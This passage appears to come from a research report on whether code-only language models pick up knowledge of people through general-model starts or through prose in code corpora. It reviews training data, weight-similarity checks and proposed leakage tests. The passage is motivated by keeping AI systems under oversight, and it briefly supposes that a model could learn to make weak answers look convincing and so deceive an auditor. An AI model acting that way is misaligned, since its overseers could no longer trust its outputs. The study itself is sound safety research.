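A general model had a smaller part in StarCoder2. The team asked a chat version of Llama 2 to rate 20,000 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. They treated the 10,000 best pairs as good examples, made bad examples by attaching the remaining answers to the wrong questions, and trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. They then used the classifier to remove poorly matched material from the full collection, leaving 11.4 million questions. Llama 2 only helped select this text, so it probably passed on very little knowledge.

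Stable Code falls between these cases. Pinnaparaju and colleagues used WizardLM, another language model, to make a set of programming prompts harder, and DeepSeek-Coder to write the answers. This text made up about 0.06% of the training mixture. It hardly matters in Stable Code, which had already inherited general training on 4 trillion tokens, but it would need to be flagged in a model with no other possible source of leaked knowledge.

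### How descriptions mislead

Pinnaparaju and colleagues list CodeGen among models trained from scratch on code and related text, but Nijkamp and colleagues report that both CodeGen code models started from the weights of earlier CodeGen models. The "from scratch" description is defensible if "CodeGen" means the whole project, since Salesforce began with random weights rather than another team's model. Even so, a code model can inherit knowledge just as well from its own company's earlier model as from another company's.

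The word "architecture" causes a similar problem. A network's architecture is how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Two models can share an architecture without sharing any learned weights. *CodeEvo* (2025) describes a DeepSeek-Coder model as based on the architecture of the general DeepSeek model, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that it started from that model's weights. Xu and colleagues say in their prose that Codex uses GPT-3 as its "underlying model architecture", and only their comparison of training set-ups makes clear that Codex also started from GPT-3's weights.

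Models with the same brand name can differ in whether they began from random weights. *SolEval* (2025), a benchmark for programs that run on blockchains, includes both generations of DeepSeek's code models. It describes DeepSeek-Coder as trained from scratch, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as a general DeepSeek-V2 model pretrained on 6 trillion more tokens. A finding about "DeepSeek-Coder" is therefore of little use as evidence about leakage unless we know which generation was tested.

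Some descriptions correctly report a model's starting weights but misstate its training data. Rozière and colleagues say that AlphaCode, InCoder and StarCoder are "trained on code only". But Li and colleagues, who built StarCoder, report that its training data included discussions of software problems, descriptions of code changes, and notebooks that mix explanation with code. They also place InCoder among models that typically learn from mixtures of text and code. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* similarly describes Code Llama's additional 500 billion to 1 trillion tokens as code, although 15% of that mixture was something else. These simplifications are harmless in a paper about programming ability, but the omitted data matters in a study of leakage.

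AlphaCode and InCoder probably began from random weights, because Rozière and colleagues distinguish both from Codex. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) says that AlphaCode's developers pretrained models with 300 million to 41 billion weights on filtered GitHub code, then fine-tuned them on programming competitions. "Pretrained" normally implies a random start, but people also use it for continued pretraining. If AlphaCode did begin from random weights, its largest version would be larger than any from-scratch model in the table. InCoder is harder to use as evidence because, according to Li and colleagues, its developers described only in general terms how they collected and filtered the data.

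The phrases "based on", "built on" and "derived from" therefore don't show on their own whether a model began from random weights. A useful description specifies how the weights were set before the first training step.

### Checking a claimed origin from the weights

When developers release a model's weights, outsiders can sometimes check whether it began from another model's weights or from random ones. Training usually changes weights in many small steps, so a model built on another tends to keep some numerical resemblance to it. Two models that began from separate random weights should not have this resemblance, even if both learned to write Python well.

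The simplest check takes the same grid of weights, or matrix, from each model. Write the entries of one matrix as a list u and the entries of the other as a list v. Their cosine similarity is

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

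If the matrices have independent random entries with an average of zero, their similarity typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in each matrix. A square matrix 2,560 entries wide has about 6.6 million entries, so chance alone would give a similarity of around 0.0004. A value of 0.2 would be roughly five hundred times as large.

A model's architecture doesn't show whether it began from random weights. PolyCoder's largest version, the CodeGen models with 2.7 billion weights and Stable Code 3B all have 32 layers, each 2,560 numbers wide. But PolyCoder started from random weights, while CodeGen-Multi started from CodeGen-NL and Stable Code started from Stable LM.

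But the matching dimensions make the models useful for calibrating the test. CodeGen-NL and CodeGen-Multi are a pair known to be related. PolyCoder and CodeGen-NL started from separate random weights, so they can serve as an unrelated pair, at least for the matrices that have the same shape and role in both. Such controls are necessary because trained weights are not purely random. Some small sets of weights conventionally start at exactly 1 and stay fairly close to it, so they look similar even in unrelated models. A sensible check would leave those out, compare the large matrices layer by layer, and see whether a suspected pair looks more like the related controls or the unrelated ones.

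High similarity across many layers would be strong evidence of shared weights, but low similarity is much weaker evidence of a random start, because long training can move a model's weights far from their starting values. A high learning rate adds to this effect by making each training step change the weights more. Rozière and colleagues kept Llama 2's original learning rate when they trained Code Llama, although the usual practice is to lower it. Code Llama would therefore be a demanding test of whether the method can still detect shared weights after half a trillion tokens of further training.

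A developer could also deliberately hide the relation between two models. The units within each layer of a network have no natural order, so the developer can shuffle them and rearrange the connecting weights to match without changing the network's behavior. A direct comparison of the weights may then find almost no similarity. Investigators can try to match up the units first, but this takes more work and becomes harder if the developer has also added or removed units.

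Weight comparison also can't detect knowledge that a model learned from another model's text. A model that started from random weights and trained on a general model's writing would have weights unrelated to the general model's. Comparison is impossible when a company keeps the weights private, as OpenAI did with Codex. Weight comparison is therefore better at exposing a false claim of a random start than at confirming a true one, and training records remain the main evidence.

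### Small, old and unevenly clean

The newest from-scratch models in the table date from early 2024, and the largest has 33 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3, a general model from later that year, has 671 billion weights, according to *SolEval*, although it uses only 37 billion per token. It processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, more than three times as many as any version of StarCoder2 and about 380 times as many as PolyCoder.

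Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, give a rough idea of the gap in ability. Xu and colleagues report that the largest CodeParrot solved 3.6% of the problems in one attempt and the largest PolyCoder 5.6%. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SantaCoder reached 18% and StarCoderBase 30.4%. Rozière and colleagues report 53% for the largest basic version of Code Llama and 67% for GPT-4, a general model from 2023. The sampling methods differ slightly between these papers, and the test provides little direct evidence about knowledge of people. But a model that rarely follows a short English description of a program will probably also struggle to follow a paragraph about who believes what.

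If PolyCoder passed a well-designed test about people, that would be strong evidence of leakage, because it would mean that even a small model with a short training run had picked up the knowledge from code. A larger model would probably learn at least as much from the same files. Failure would be less informative, because PolyCoder might simply be too weak. Failures by these small models also offer limited reassurance about the proposal to train advanced AI only on technical material, which concerns far more capable systems.

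Choosing a stronger model usually means accepting a less restricted corpus. PolyCoder and CodeParrot have the narrowest data and the least ability. The largest DeepSeek-Coder has far more capacity, but its corpus includes those Chinese articles, and outsiders can't search it. The larger StarCoder2 models have an open corpus that includes Wikipedia.

StarCoderBase is probably the best compromise for many tests. It has 15.5 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, its corpus is searchable, and the natural language in that corpus comes from software projects. It is less suitable for testing knowledge of named individuals, because Li and colleagues replaced the names and email addresses they detected with placeholders before training. If StarCoderBase can't identify a programmer, the redaction may be the reason.

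## Training runs that compare a general start with a random start

Several teams have trained the same network on the same code from two starting points, a general checkpoint and random weights. If nothing else differs, any gap between the resulting models must come from the general checkpoint. Testing both models' knowledge of people could therefore show how much of that knowledge a code model inherits. The teams instead tested whether a general start makes a model better at programming. Their results are still relevant to leakage, but they are easy to overinterpret.

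### Three large code models

Chen and colleagues were surprised to see no improvement in Codex from starting with GPT-3's weights instead of random ones. They suggest that the training set, 159 GB of Python from 54 million public repositories, may have been too large for the start to matter. Models that started from GPT did need less training to converge, so the team kept the general start for all later experiments. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is unclear how small a difference they would have noticed.

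Rozière and colleagues trained a second model with 7 billion weights from scratch on Code Llama's data mixture and compared the two models' loss, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. By the end of its training, the from-scratch model had only reached the loss that Code Llama reached about halfway through, with 240 billion fewer tokens. The gap grew as training went on.

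Some of that head start came from the 80 billion tokens of code in Llama 2's own training. But even counting these, Code Llama had processed only about 300 billion tokens of code by the halfway point, against 425 billion for the twin. So Llama 2's ordinary text probably helped too. Some of that help may have been in predicting the natural language in the mixture, which both models had to predict along with the code.

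Pinnaparaju and colleagues ran a similar comparison for Stable Code, but scored the models on coding performance. To compare the models at equal amounts of code, they counted the code that Stable LM had already processed. The model that started from Stable LM stayed ahead throughout. The researchers conclude that training on natural language improves a model's coding. But they didn't count the far larger amount of other text in Stable LM's training, so the comparison doesn't show that a general start is the better use of a fixed computing budget. They plot the lead but don't state its size.

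### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, studied the benefit of a general start more systematically. They trained models of many sizes on Python datasets of many sizes until each model's performance stopped improving. Some models started from random weights, and others from weights already trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

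They express the benefit as an amount of Python. Suppose a model with a general start trains on some Python and reaches a certain loss. A model of the same size with a random start would need more Python to reach the same loss, and the extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python is scarce, a short formula fits the results well:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python in the training set, and N is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. For models first trained on general text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

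For a model with 40 million weights trained on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T is 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38, or about 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, which is roughly 142 million characters. The general start is therefore equivalent to training on about 475 times as much Python as the model was given. Hernandez and colleagues directly measured a figure closer to 1,000 times for this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for an individual result.

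The benefit shrinks as the technical data grows because α is far below 1. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about half, so the ratio of D_T to the real data falls by a factor of 6.6. For the same small model, that ratio drops from 475 to 72 with 3 million characters of Python, and to 11 with 30 million.

This helps explain the Codex result. For 12 billion weights and 159 GB of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 13 billion characters, if one byte counts as one character. That adds only 8% to the real data, an advantage a team could easily miss. The calculation is rough, because Hernandez and colleagues fitted the formula to cases where Python was scarce and found that the fit broke down with more data.

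The Codex and Stable Code findings can both be right, because the lead from a general start can become very small without disappearing. Chen and colleagues seem to have compared the models' final performance. Pinnaparaju and colleagues followed their models during training, when faster convergence alone can keep one model ahead for a long time. Stable LM had also been trained on a lot of code, so more of what it had learned was useful for Stable Code.

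The formula fits Code Llama less well. For 7 billion weights and the 859 GB of code in its training set, the formula predicts a benefit of about 15 billion characters, or roughly 4 billion tokens, but the measured saving was 240 billion tokens. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the formula compares models that have got all they can from a fixed dataset. Both Code Llama models were probably still improving when training stopped, so the measured saving includes the benefit of faster convergence. Llama 2 had also trained on far more text than Hernandez and colleagues' starting models. Even so, the mismatch is a good reason not to use the formula for exact predictions about modern models.

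The exponent β means that larger models gain more from a general start. When Hernandez and colleagues held the amount of Python fixed and increased the number of weights, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving, while models with a general start kept improving. Technical text is limited, so developers of large technical models have a strong incentive to start from general weights. Anyone who wants a large STEM AI to be clean would have to give up that advantage, and probably some capability with it.

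A general start can also hurt performance. With plenty of Python, Hernandez and colleagues' smallest models did better from random weights, and the general start still held them back with 10 or even 100 times the Python they should have needed. The team calls this ossification and doesn't know whether it happens in large models. If it does, a long run on code may never fully remove the effects of the general start. But lasting effects on how well a model learns Python need not involve any knowledge of people.

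The formula's constants describe transfer only from English text to Python, so they can't be used to calculate how much knowledge of people a model gets from Python. Transfer could be large in either direction and almost absent in the other.

### Smaller pairs

Two older projects report scores for both starting points. In *CodeBERT* (2020), Feng, Guo and colleagues trained models with 125 million weights on functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program, in six programming languages. One pair of models learned from 2.1 million functions with their documentation, and another pair from code alone. In each pair, one model started from random weights and the other from RoBERTa, a general English model. The team then fine-tuned the models to pick the function that matched an English description over 999 wrong ones. A model earns 1 point for ranking the right function first, 1/2 for second,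 1/3 for third and so on, and its score is the average.

In *CodeXGLUE*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained two pairs of models on code, each model with 124 million weights. In each pair, CodeGPT started from random weights and CodeGPT-adapted started from GPT-2's weights. They trained one pair on 1.1 million Python functions and the other on 1.6 million Java functions. They tested the models on completing unfinished code and on writing Java from an English description, and scored the second task with CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to a reference program.

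The last column of the table gives the scores of RoBERTa and GPT-2 without the extra stage of training on code. The teams also fine-tuned these models on each task.

| Models and task | Random start | General start | General model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, code search | 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.697 |
| Code-only variant, code search | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.697 |
| CodeGPT, code completion | 70.65 | 71.28 | 69.69 |
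| CodeGPT, Java from a description | 32.71 | 35.98 | 29.69 |

The general start helped every time. In code search, it mostly helped more where there was less training data, as the formula would suggest. In Ruby, CodeBERT had about 53,000 documented functions and gained 0.12. In JavaScript, it had 143,000 and gained 0.10. In Python, Java and PHP, it had about 460,000 to 660,000 each and gained between 0.03 and 0.04. Go is an exception, with 319,000 functions and a gain of less than 0.01.

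The amount of English in the task also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues removed the comments from the files they used for code completion, and on that task the general start raised CodeGPT's score by about 1%. It raised the score by 10% when the model had to work from an English description. The two tasks are scored on different scales, so this comparison is only suggestive. But questions about people depend on ordinary language even more than these descriptions do, so the gap between the two starts is probably much wider on such questions than on any coding task.

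Chen and colleagues found that starting from GPT-3's weights made no difference to how well Codex coded. This doesn't show that Codex can replace a model trained from scratch in a study of leakage. Two models can be equally good at Python even if only one has learned what a landlord is, because very little Python depends on it. The comparisons above all measured loss or coding skill, not how much either model had learned about people.

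### Filtering one topic out of general text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a design much closer to what a leakage test needs. They started every model from random weights, kept the architecture and the amount of training the same, and changed only the training text. Then they tested the models on the topic they had removed from the text.

The topic was biology that could help someone build a weapon, and knowledge of it was measured with harmless stand-in questions about virology and laboratory methods. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a short final stage. The weaker filter used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the final stage, so only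 4.96% were removed there.

The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though still worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

The team also tried to teach the finished models the missing topic. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as was withstood by models whose knowledge the team had tried to suppress after training. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. A model that never learned something therefore differs greatly from one that learned it but no longer shows it, which supports using recovery tests on inherited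 models.

There are several reasons to doubt that knowledge about people could be removed as cleanly, though it would be encouraging for STEM AI if it could. One is that it is hard to know what a filter should search for. A blocklist for human motives would need terms like "wants" and "because", and it would remove nearly everything, including most of a mathematics textbook.

The filtered models were also trained on the rest of the general text, so they could read the test questions and probably failed the ones on virology because they didn't know the subject. A model trained only on code might fail a question about people because it can't understand the sentence. The test questions were also mostly about facts, whereas predicting where someone will look for her keys is closer to a skill.

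O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, which is discouraging for STEM AI. A system trained without knowledge of people will still receive instructions, corrections and complaints from its operators. If it can read these as well as the filtered models could read a biology abstract, it may learn a good deal about those operators while it works. However, the filtered models had learned ordinary English and plenty of other biology, so a code-only model might understand much less of such text.

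### Testing the CodeGPT pair on people

CodeGPT and CodeGPT-adapted would make an easy first test of knowledge about people. Anyone can download the Python versions, Microsoft's *CodeGPT-small-py* and *CodeGPT-small-py-adaptedGPT2*. The test would also include GPT-2, the general model that CodeGPT-adapted started from, and an untrained network of the same design to show what a model scores with no knowledge.

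The questions have to suit models that have mostly seen short functions. Each question can be the start of a comment or a piece of data, and the test can compare the probabilities the model gives to two endings. For facts about society, the prompt could be a table of opening times that breaks off after "nightclub" or after "library", with "22:00" and "09:00" as the endings. For beliefs, the story of the moved keys can have two versions, in which Ben moves Anna's key from a drawer to a shelf either while she is out or while she watches. In the two endings, Anna will look for the key in the "drawer" or on the "shelf".

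Each question thus has two contexts, A and B, and two endings, a and b, where a fits A and b fits B. The model gets it right if

log P(a | A) − log P(b | A) > log P(a | B) − log P(b | B),

which means that moving from B to A makes ending a more likely relative to ending b. A model that simply prefers "09:00" everywhere gains nothing from it, because the preference appears on both sides and cancels out. This also reduces a problem with the pair, which is that the two models have different vocabularies. Lu and colleagues built a new one from code for CodeGPT and kept GPT-2's for CodeGPT-adapted, so the models may split the same ending into different tokens.

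Guessing gives 50%. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be unlikely to arise by luck. Researchers should still check the questions for shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their original four-option test, where guessing would give 25%. They also dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question. Researchers should also search the training functions for the test sentences and close copies.

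Every question about people should have a control question that requires the same reading but no knowledge of people. For the key story, the control question would be where the key is now. If a model can't answer that, its answer to the question about people doesn't show whether it understands beliefs.

Models this small take little compute to train, so researchers could add controls. A model trained from random weights with GPT-2's vocabulary would show whether the vocabulary matters. Another, trained on the same functions with comments and quoted text removed and names replaced by meaningless labels, would show whether any knowledge came from the words that programmers chose. The test also needs a matching model trained from random weights on a similar amount of ordinary English.

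The table gives an interpretation of each main outcome, assuming that the model trained on English passes and that CodeGPT can handle the partner questions.

| CodeGPT | CodeGPT-adapted | GPT-2 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Either | Either | The code probably taught the knowledge, which is strong evidence of leakage |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | CodeGPT-adapted probably inherited the knowledge, and the code taught little of it at this scale |
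| Fail | Pass | Fail | The code may have taught the knowledge only to a model that already knew English |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Training on code erased or hid what GPT-2 knew, and a recovery test could show which |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | No sign of leakage, though only at this small scale |

For facts about society, the most likely outcome is probably that only CodeGPT fails. That would directly show a code model passing a test of knowledge about people because of its general start. For beliefs, all three models may well be too weak, and the model trained on English would probably fail too. The pair is also a poor test of knowledge about named individuals, because Lu and colleagues trained on separate functions, so the models would rarely have seen the lines at the top of a file where programmers put their names.

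Scores would be more informative than a pass or fail, and they could be expressed as amounts of English text, using a method based on Hernandez and colleagues' work. Researchers could train a series of small models from random weights on increasing amounts of ordinary English, and find the one that matches CodeGPT on questions about people. The amount of English used to train that model would be the effective data transferred from code to knowledge about people. Restricting the data would look much more promising if 1.1 million functions were equivalent to a few pages of a novel than if they were equivalent to a shelf of novels.

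Researchers should then repeat the experiment with a larger pair of models, and Rozière and colleagues have already trained one. If Meta kept the weights of the Code Llama version trained from scratch, researchers could ask both 7-billion-weight models the same questions, although the natural language in that version's training data would make a pass harder to interpret.

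## How much ordinary language code models read

More than a fifth of the training material for StarCoderBase, a code model, was documents, discussions and web pages from GitHub. Any knowledge of people in the model may come from this text rather than from programs. To interpret a test of a code model, we therefore need to know how much of its corpus is ordinary human language and what that language is about.

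### StarCoderBase's training data

Li and colleagues list the volume of every source they used. Four of the sources consist largely of text:

- Markdown is a simple document format, which programmers use for the "readme" files that introduce a project.
- GitHub issues are discussion threads in which people report faults and ask for features.
- HTML is the format of web pages.
- Jupyter notebooks alternate explanation with runnable code.

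Git commits are a borderline case because each one records a change to a file along with a short message from the person who made it.

| Source | Volume | Share | Tokens out of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 74.9 GB | 9.8% | 98B |
| GitHub issues | 54.4 GB | 7.1% | 71B |
| HTML | 29.4 GB | 3.8% | 38B |
| Notebooks | 13.1 GB | 1.7% | 17B |
| These four together | 171.8 GB | 22.4% | 224B |
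| Git commits | 32.0 GB | 4.2% | 42B |

The token counts assume that every source yields about the same number of tokens per gigabyte. Li and colleagues put natural language at "roughly 20%" of the training tokens, but their rounded figures for the four sources add up to 23%. Their percentages also imply a total of about 767 GB, which doesn't quite match the 799 GB they print. With a total of 799 GB, the four sources would make up 21.5%.

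The choice of what to count matters about as much as these discrepancies. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the report on a later open code model, classes HTML as code, and Markdown and smaller formats such as TeX, which scientists use for papers, as text. By that rule, StarCoderBase's share would be just under 20%. Counting both HTML and the smaller formats would bring it to between 23% and 24%.

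The 224 billion tokens include repeated passes over the same text. StarCoder's extra Python training used 35 billion tokens for about two passes over 60.4 GB, so one token is roughly 3.5 bytes. At that rate, the four sources contain about 50 billion tokens, and the model went through them four or five times.

This is a lot of text even for a general language model. The 1913 model mentioned earlier trained on 54 billion tokens of English, and talkie on 260 billion. StarCoderBase processed almost as many tokens from its four text sources as talkie did in total. Some of those tokens weren't prose, because readme files contain code samples, issues contain error logs, and an HTML file could pass the team's filter with only a fifth of it visible to a reader. But even if only half were, StarCoderBase would have processed over 100 billion tokens of prose.

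### Comments inside code files

None of these figures includes the English inside code files, such as comments and docstrings (short descriptions of what a function does). Ben Allal and colleagues measured some of it for SantaCoder by comparing the number of characters in each file's comments with the number in its code. About 20% of Python and Java files and 45% of JavaScript files had no comments.

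The training data for the final SantaCoder model excluded files whose ratio of comments to code was below 1% or above 80%. Comments therefore made up at least 1% of every file, or at least 2 billion of the 236 billion training tokens. The real figure is probably much higher, but the paper doesn't report the average share of comments.

About 734 billion of StarCoderBase's training tokens came from neither the four text sources nor commits. Each percentage point of comments in that code would add about 7 billion tokens of natural language. If comments made up a hypothetical 10% of the code, they would supply more tokens than all the GitHub issues.

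Some comments aren't prose. Huang and colleagues found copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of code files, and programmers also use comments to switch off old code. Programs also contain natural language outside their comments. A hospital's admission form might have fields called "next of kin" and "insurance provider", and a payroll program might print "overtime requires your manager's approval". A count of comments would miss this text, which could teach a model quite a lot about society.

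### What discussions could teach

GitHub issues are the most likely of the four sources to teach a model to predict what people believe or do. Suppose a user insists that a library is broken, but the maintainer sees from the log that the user has installed the wrong version. To predict the user's next message, a model has to track what the user still believes, as in the story of the moved keys. Other threads contain requests, refusals, apologies and attempts to change a maintainer's mind.

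Li and colleagues prepared the threads in a way that probably made them more useful for learning about people. They removed bot comments and issues with very short messages. They kept threads with at least two participants, and threads by one person only if they were fairly short. They also replaced usernames with numbers, which protects privacy but still shows which comments came from the same participant. About 30.9 million threads remained, averaging around 1,800 characters. The team chose these filters to improve quality and didn't measure how many threads contain persuasion or disagreement, so we can only guess how much a model could learn about people from them.

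StarCoder2's training data goes further by recording approval explicitly. It includes 10.3 billion tokens from Stack Overflow, and Lozhkov and colleagues added the number of upvotes after each answer, with a label if it was the selected answer. A model trained to continue this text is therefore trained to predict from an answer how much people liked it. Such a model is very close to the network Kumar and Garrabrant warned about, which predicts whether people would approve of an outcome.

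The corpus also has 19.5 billion tokens of pull requests, in which a programmer proposes a change and others review it. The reviews carry labels such as "approved" or "rejected". The team discarded any pull request that nobody had approved or merged, so the model was trained mostly on proposals that reviewers had eventually accepted. Even StarCoderBase received a weaker signal of approval, because one time in five its training text gave the project's popularity, in one of five bands, before the code.

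Programmers mostly upvote answers that work, so a model could predict the votes fairly well just by learning to recognise good code. It may also learn what makes a weak answer look convincing, which would matter much more for deceiving an auditor. A developer who wanted to keep a system from learning its reviewers' tastes should therefore still remove the votes, labels and popularity bands before training. The system would lose little, since the technical content would stay.

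### What documents and data could teach

Models are more likely to learn facts about society and named individuals from Markdown and HTML. Besides software, people use GitHub to host personal websites, course notes and club pages, and many write these in Markdown or HTML. Li and colleagues don't report how much of the Markdown or HTML is about software.

Other evidence suggests that repositories contain a good deal of unrelated writing. Huang and colleagues found that a substantial portion of the GitHub plain text files they examined had nothing to do with code. They kept about 3% of the volume because of file names such as "readme" or "todo", and about 7% more because a classifier judged it relevant to code. Markdown files may well be more technical than plain text files, but StarCoderBase's Markdown went through no comparable filter, and cleaning removed less than half a percent of its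 volume.

Heavy cleaning reduced the HTML from 147 GB to 29 GB. The filter removed files with little visible text, so it would discard an empty page template and keep a charity's page about its founders. This is sensible for a language model, which learns little from repeated markup, but it tends to keep the pages that contain information about people. Lozhkov and colleagues cut HTML by a larger proportion, from about 2,420 GB to 99 GB, partly because they expected HTML to be ordinary web pages and Markdown to be documentation.

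Li and colleagues did the opposite with data files. They had 338 GB of JSON, a common format for structured data such as a list of past presidents or a table of opening hours. They filtered it down to 5.6 GB and counted that as only 1 GB during training, so that the model would learn the format without memorizing the contents. This probably kept out many facts about society. But they kept 11 GB of SQL, a database language, at full weight, and SQL files can contain records as well as queries.

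Notebooks contain data analysis, and much of the data people analyse is about other people. StarCoder2's training data includes notebooks from Kaggle, a data science site. Lozhkov and colleagues added the dataset's title and description where they could find them, and for 8.6% of the notebooks they also added details of the data and four sample rows. If one of these datasets recorded salaries by occupation and sex, the notebook could teach a model facts about society that could also form the basis of a stereotype.

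Commits are less informative. They usefully pair a message about what someone intended with the change they made, but the intention is nearly always about the code itself, and the message is usually far shorter than the code around it.

Names and contact details run through all of these sources, although the StarCoder teams tried to remove many of them.

### Other models trained from scratch

The table orders several models by how much of their training data came from text sources outside code files. The token counts assume that each team sampled its sources in proportion to their size.

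| Model | Share from text sources | Tokens during training | Main text sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, 3B weights | about 25% | about 780B | Markdown, HTML, notebooks, issues, Stack Overflow |
| StarCoder2, 15B weights | about 23% | about 930B | The same, plus scientific papers, mathematical web pages and Wikipedia |
| StarCoderBase | 22% | 224B | Markdown, issues, HTML, notebooks |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 13% | about 260B | Markdown, Stack Exchange, Chinese articles |
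| OpenCoder, 8B weights | at least 9% | at least 220B | Web pages related to code, notebooks |
| SantaCoder | none | none | Only text inside Python, Java and JavaScript files |
| PolyCoder | none | none | Only text inside files in twelve programming languages |
| CodeParrot | none | none | Only text inside Python files |

According to *DeepSeek-Coder*, that model's 13% is 10% code-related English text and 3% Chinese articles. The StarCoder2 figures are estimates, because Lozhkov and colleagues don't give an overall share. For the largest version, they count 73.7 billion tokens of issues, Stack Overflow threads, documentation, scientific papers, mathematical web pages and Wikipedia, and 32.7 billion tokens of notebooks. They give Markdown and HTML only by volume, 343 GB in total, which is about 100 billion tokens at 3.5 bytes each. The total is about 206 billion of the corpus's 913 billion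 tokens.

The smallest StarCoder2 trained without those last three sources, but its natural-language share is probably slightly higher than the largest version's because the team also left out about 600 less common programming languages, which made the whole corpus smaller. This estimate assumes that the Markdown and HTML stayed the same.

The smallest version is still the better choice for a leakage test, because the share of ordinary language doesn't show how much of that text is about things other than software. Wikipedia makes up only 0.7% of the largest version's corpus, but that model made about four and a half passes over its data, so it processed roughly 27 billion tokens of encyclopedia articles. A billion tokens of encyclopedia articles would probably teach a model far more about society than a billion tokens of installation instructions.

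OpenCoder also uses a broad definition of "related to code". Huang and colleagues describe how to build a code model from scratch with a corpus of 960 billion tokens. They trained a classifier on web pages that resembled technical material and ran it over large general collections of web text. They treated a website as related to code if more than 10% of its pages matched, then marked by hand which parts of the site to include. This yielded about 74 billion tokens, or 7.7% of the corpus. The share in the table is a minimum because the team also collected 178 GB of text files from GitHub, which the corpus breakdown doesn't list separately.

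OpenCoder has another problem as evidence about leakage, because it trained directly on a small amount of text written by general language models before any instruction tuning. This text consisted of programming exercises and textbook passages, and made up about 3.6 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a final training stage.

At the bottom of the table, "none" means only that there were no separate text files. Xu and colleagues removed only duplicates and very large or very short files from PolyCoder's corpus, while CodeParrot's developers also removed files with very long lines or few letters and digits, which are often data. PolyCoder may therefore have been trained on more lists and records embedded in code, although its corpus was restricted to program files.

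### What happens when the mixture changes

The ideal experiment would be to train several models that differ only in what share of their training data is natural language, then ask each the same questions about people. These teams mostly compared their models on programming, but some of the models would be useful for such a test.

Ben Allal and colleagues trained one version of SantaCoder with the filter on comments and one without. The filter removed files with almost no comments and files that were nearly all comments, which made up about 20% of the data by volume. It raised success on HumanEval by 0 to 2 percentage points, depending on the programming language, and slightly lowered some scores on another programming test. Neither test measures knowledge of people. The team released its models, so researchers could ask both versions about people, but the answers would be hard to interpret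 because the filter may have changed the total amount of English very little.

PolyCoder and GPT-Neo, the general model trained on the Pile, differ much more in their training text. Xu and colleagues built the largest PolyCoder with 2.7 billion weights, the same size as one version of GPT-Neo. PolyCoder processed 39 billion tokens of code, while GPT-Neo processed 32 billion tokens of code and 388 billion of other text. GPT-Neo solved slightly more HumanEval problems in one attempt, 6.4% against 5.6%, but PolyCoder predicted code better in five of the twelve programming languages. Xu and colleagues suspect that text about software helped GPT-Neo.

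The two models processed similar amounts of code, which makes the comparison useful for studying leakage. If both answered questions about people equally well, GPT-Neo's extra 388 billion tokens would seem to have added little that the test could detect, and code would be the likely source of PolyCoder's knowledge. A large gap in GPT-Neo's favour is much more likely. That would show how much a model of this size can learn about people from the additional text, making PolyCoder's failure more informative. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since GPT-Neo trained for about ten times as many tokens and on a different selection of code.

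Only the version of OpenCoder with 8 billion weights trained on the web pages, because its developers hadn't finished collecting them when they trained the version with 1.5 billion weights. If only the larger version could answer a question about people, the web pages might be the reason, but so might its size. To tell which, researchers would need to train a small model with the web pages or a large one without them.

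CodeParrot was trained on a very narrow corpus of Python code. Xu and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better. On Python, CodeParrot's perplexity was 2.95, slightly better than PolyCoder's 3.18. On C, which it hadn't trained on, its perplexity was 19.23, against PolyCoder's 2.33. If so little carries over from Python to another programming language, we should expect even less to carry over to a paragraph about human motives. Poor scores on such a paragraph might then show only that CodeParrot can't read it.

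A broader corpus can have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues accidentally left the programming language Swift out of StarCoderBase's training files. StarCoderBase still solved 16.7% of a set of Swift problems in one attempt, and StarCoder, the same model with extra training on Python, solved 22.7%. CodeGen-Multi, which was trained on general text and six other programming languages, solved 1.25% of the same problems.

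StarCoderBase's result has two plausible explanations. Swift resembles other languages in the corpus, so the model may have inferred much of it from them. People also paste Swift code into issues and readme files, which stayed in the corpus even though the Swift files were missing. The researchers don't establish which mattered more.

The mistake was, in effect, a small test of restricted data, and the restriction failed. Removing the files devoted to a subject does not remove what other files contain about it, especially when a fifth of the corpus is people writing to one another. The analogy with knowledge of people is limited. A model that can write dozens of programming languages has already learned most of what it needs to write Swift, but it can't learn where a woman will look for her keys from the rules of a programming language. If a code model can answer that question, the likely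 reason is its natural-language sources. Researchers could check by training the same model again without the issues, Markdown, HTML and notebooks, and then without the comments.

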